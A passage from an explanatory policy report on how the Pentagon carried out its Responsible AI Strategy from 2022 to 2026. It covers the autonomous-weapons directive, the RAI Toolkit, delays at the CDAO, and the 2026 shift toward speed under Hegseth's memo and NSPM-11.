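A better test is to set aside everything the Board had also recommended. That removes testing, training and most of high-risk review, since the Board had wanted the JAIC to sort uses of AI by risk. It also removes the change to the requirements process, which the commission proposed as part of its advice on testing. Five of the nine recommendations in the table remain: RAI leads in each service, standard documentation, contract terms, a channel for concerns, and appeals. The strategy has some version of the first four, which is more overlap than one would expect if the Pentagon had only been carrying out the Board's advice.

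Some of the four have other plausible sources. Documentation for datasets and models was already common advice among AI researchers, and the Pentagon has long had an inspector general to whom staff can report wrongdoing. The RAI leads are harder to explain without the commission, which had publicly proposed extending the post to the services 15 months before the strategy came out. The extension was also a natural step, though, because the JAIC had one such official.

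The contract terms are the best documented. The commission drafted the purchasing assessment in March 2020, Congress enacted it as section 235, and Patel cited it as useful to her office. Hicks then asked for recommendations on including responsible AI in purchasing requirements and supply-chain risk management. Congress had added a question about supply chains to the final act, though neither the commission's draft nor Stefanik's amendment had included them. Hicks did not cite section 235, so the connection is an inference. If it is right, the commission influenced this part of the strategy mainly by getting Congress to ask the Pentagon a question.

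## What was carried out, July 2022 to December 2026

The Pentagon carried out some of the RAI Strategy in its first two and a half years. In January 2023 it wrote the five principles into its directive on autonomous weapons, and in November 2023 it published the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of checks for AI projects. But the Toolkit was voluntary, and other parts of the strategy ran years late. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" and told the department to put speed first. His memo did not cancel the principles, the Hicks memo or the RAI Strategy by name.

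### The principles enter weapons policy

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The first version dates from 2012, before the commission existed. Hicks approved a revised version that took effect on 25 January 2023. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), prints the five principles in full and requires any AI in these weapons to be consistent with them and with the RAI Strategy.

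The directive has more force than the Hicks memo because it generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development starts and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A weapon has to go through both approvals again if a change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings takes it outside what they approved.

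The directive does not require this review for weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person, or for supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles. It also does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, so the vehicle-spotting software would be exempt if it only labelled video for analysts. If the Army connected it to an armed drone that attacked vehicles without an operator choosing the target, the drone would need both approvals.

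Officials reviewing a weapon still had no minimum standard to apply. The directive required the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also required that office and the CDAO to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. Engineers had lacked such requirements since February 2020, and the directive set no deadline for writing them.

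Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense a few days later mostly agreed. They thought the new flowchart and working group made the review process usable, but found no major new limits on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

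Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the reviews enforce the principles. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### How the Responsible AI Toolkit works

The Toolkit is an online guide for people who design, buy or use AI. The CDAO's responsible AI division built it with outside experts and the RAI Working Council that Hicks had set up, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). The Toolkit was one product of a strategy with more than 60 lines of effort.

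Its core is an assessment called SHIELD, named after its six steps. Teams write "Statements of Concern", which are short factual descriptions of what could go wrong, and use them to plan fixes. A separate risk guide called DAGR helps them find the risks. Here is how a team might take the readiness software through the steps, with invented results:

1. **Set foundations.** The team identifies the laws, policies and risks that apply. One Statement of Concern is that the software may miss women at risk more often than men.
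2. **Hone operationalizations.** The team turns the concern into something it can measure, such as the miss rate for each sex.
3. **Improve and innovate.** It collects more data on women and retrains the model.
4. **Evaluate status.** It tests again and finds that the miss rate for women has fallen from 40% to 25%, against 15% for men.
5. **Log for traceability.** It records the result and the remaining gap.
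6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** It keeps checking both rates after doctors start using the software.

The team would know much more about its software after this, but it would still have to decide for itself whether 25% is good enough. The CDAO wrote that DAGR's questions are neither "go/no-go criteria" nor permission to operate a system.

CSIAC's briefing *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) lists data cards and model cards among the tools for documentation. These are short standard records of where a dataset came from, or how a team built and tested a model. They cover much of what the commission wanted developers to write down. The commission also wanted agencies to require such records in future purchases, but CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) describes a "voluntary process", so a supplier has to provide a model card only if its contract requires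 one.

The Toolkit was also unfinished. The CDAO described the Toolkit's list of tools as illustrative and expected to replace many of them with tools it would develop or buy. It later added a version for generative AI, which produces text and images. That version included 33 more tools and a guide to help users decide whether they need generative AI.

Another Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, began working the principles into its projects in March 2020, the same month as the commission's first ethics recommendations. It tried them out in several prototypes and published its own guidelines in November 2021, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. So the Pentagon had practical experience to draw on that did not come from the commission.

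In October 2024 Hicks said that other agencies, allies and leading technology companies were using the department's responsible AI resources (*DoD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*, 2024). The report does not give the number of the Pentagon's own projects that used them, which would be a better measure of success.

### Offices, training and testing

It is unclear whether the military services ever appointed the RAI leads that the strategy called for. The CDAO had a responsible AI division in November 2023. Matthew Johnson was its acting chief in February 2024, according to *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024). It is also unclear what happened to the division after that.

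The CDAO spent its first years without a clear mandate. In February 2022 the deputy secretary ordered a charter for it by 1 June. The charter and its accompanying instruction were still drafts in June 2024, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024). Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The evaluation found that the rest of the department did not clearly understand what the CDAO was responsible for. The Inspector General had also planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI, but dropped that part to concentrate on the missing policy.

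The Inspector General recommended that the CDAO publish a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI adoption strategy, and that it finish the charter and the instruction. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed, but it supplied the finished plan, which closed the first recommendation, and said the instruction was forthcoming.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had raised the same problem earlier. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined the Pentagon's AI strategies, its inventory of AI projects and the cooperation between its offices, and made seven recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with all of them, and by August 2026 GAO had closed six. The remaining one is for the Pentagon to define who does what on AI. The CDAO's charter came out in November 2024, 29 months late, but the Pentagon has yet to finish the document setting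 out everyone else's duties. Officials now expect to complete it, along with an updated charter, by April 2027, five years after GAO's recommendation.

A reorganisation caused part of the latest delay. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under the under secretary for research. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said he wanted to connect AI research with its use in the field and deliver new tools faster. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought that whatever the intent, the message to the force was "This isn't a priority." The move probably hurt the RAI Strategy, because many of the strategy's tasks depended on the CDAO persuading offices it did not control.

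The Pentagon did not know who its AI workforce was, so no one can calculate what share of these workers have had training in responsible AI. GAO found that the department had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying them, according to FEDweek. It is also unclear how many people have taken any such training.

The Pentagon was also slow to change how it bought AI. In June 2023, more than two years after Congress ordered the section 235 assessment, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, as Inside Defense reported. In April 2026, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases by the Pentagon and other agencies and found that the agencies did not systematically collect lessons from them, which made it harder to reuse good contract terms and improve testing, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

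In 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI to help create a framework for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, according to CDO Magazine. But in 2026 the Pentagon proposed in its budget request to cut funding for its independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 2023 directive had made this office responsible for overseeing realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and judging whether major programmes met them.

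### "Responsible AI" gets a new meaning

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, which by then also used the name Department of War. In a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", the Department of War (2026) rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. In a speech three days later, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI."

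Hegseth was attacking diversity programmes, but the "equitable" principle also covers errors such as the readiness software's higher miss rate for women. Commanders have reason to fix such errors whatever they think of diversity programmes.

In June, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which restored some of what Hegseth's definition had left out. The table compares the five principles with both sets of instructions.

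| Principle | Hegseth's memo and speech, January 2026 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | AI used within the law | Commanders and agency heads stay accountable |
| Equitable | Rejected by name in the speech; models must be "objective" | No "ideological bias" |
| Traceable | Documentation of interfaces, so that other companies can connect their products | No direct counterpart |
| Reliable | Secure use | Reliable and robust systems, with rigorous testing |
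| Governable | No direct counterpart | People can monitor a system and correct it |

The formal status of the older policies is less clear. Until the Pentagon replaces the 2023 weapons directive, it still requires consistency with the five principles and the RAI Strategy. The January memo doesn't mention the principles, the RAI Strategy or the Hicks memo, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The principles therefore formally remain in weapons policy, but the department's leaders use a different definition. There is little sign that they still use the Hicks memo or the RAI Strategy to direct the department's work.

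Several of the memo's orders change how the commission's themes work in practice:

- **Governance.** Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an "AI Integration Lead". This resembles the commission's idea of a responsible AI lead in every service, but the new leads are to build AI into the way the military fights.
- **Waivers.** A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The five principles, the RAI Strategy and Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so the board could apparently waive them.
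- **Testing.** Hegseth ordered the removal of "blockers" in areas that include "test and evaluation and certification". He might have meant that testers should face fewer obstacles. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing rules as an obstacle too.
- **Contracts.** Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to include standard language allowing "any lawful use".

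The commission had wanted contracts to place duties on suppliers, such as keeping records and allowing monitoring. The new "any lawful use" clause instead stops suppliers from limiting how the Pentagon uses their models. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association, the company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute made the Pentagon's own rules more important, because under such a clause only the law and department policy limit what the military does with a model.

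### The case for speed and the case against

Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) said that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made the military depend on single suppliers. It also said that rivals were deploying AI with little regard for human oversight.

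This argument has some force. AI models improve so quickly that a two-year approval process would leave staff with far worse tools than the public can buy. The Pentagon's record on responsible AI also supports the complaint about bureaucracy, since it finished one office's charter 29 months late. A quick check and a fast release make sense for a tool that drafts routine emails.

The argument is much weaker for weapons. If the supplier of the vehicle-spotting software updates its model every few months, each update may fix some errors and introduce others, and only new tests will show which. Faster releases therefore require more testing capacity, but the Pentagon wanted to cut its test office's budget.

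NSPM-11 recognises at least part of this problem. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods and develop a training curriculum, and it called for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money. These orders resemble the commission's advice on testing and training, though the memorandum does not mention the commission. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless described the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

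NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked how the Pentagon would protect them if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and by early December there was no public report of a new directive. The Pentagon issued other AI rules in that period, including procedures for using AI to write software, which took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

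The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association. Weapons would have to record how they select targets, which would restore some of the "traceable" principle. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

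The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. If Congress passes it, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive these requirements, because the board can waive only rules that are not set by statute. But the draft's main safeguards concern the use of force, so they would do little for a sailor whom the readiness software had wrongly flagged.
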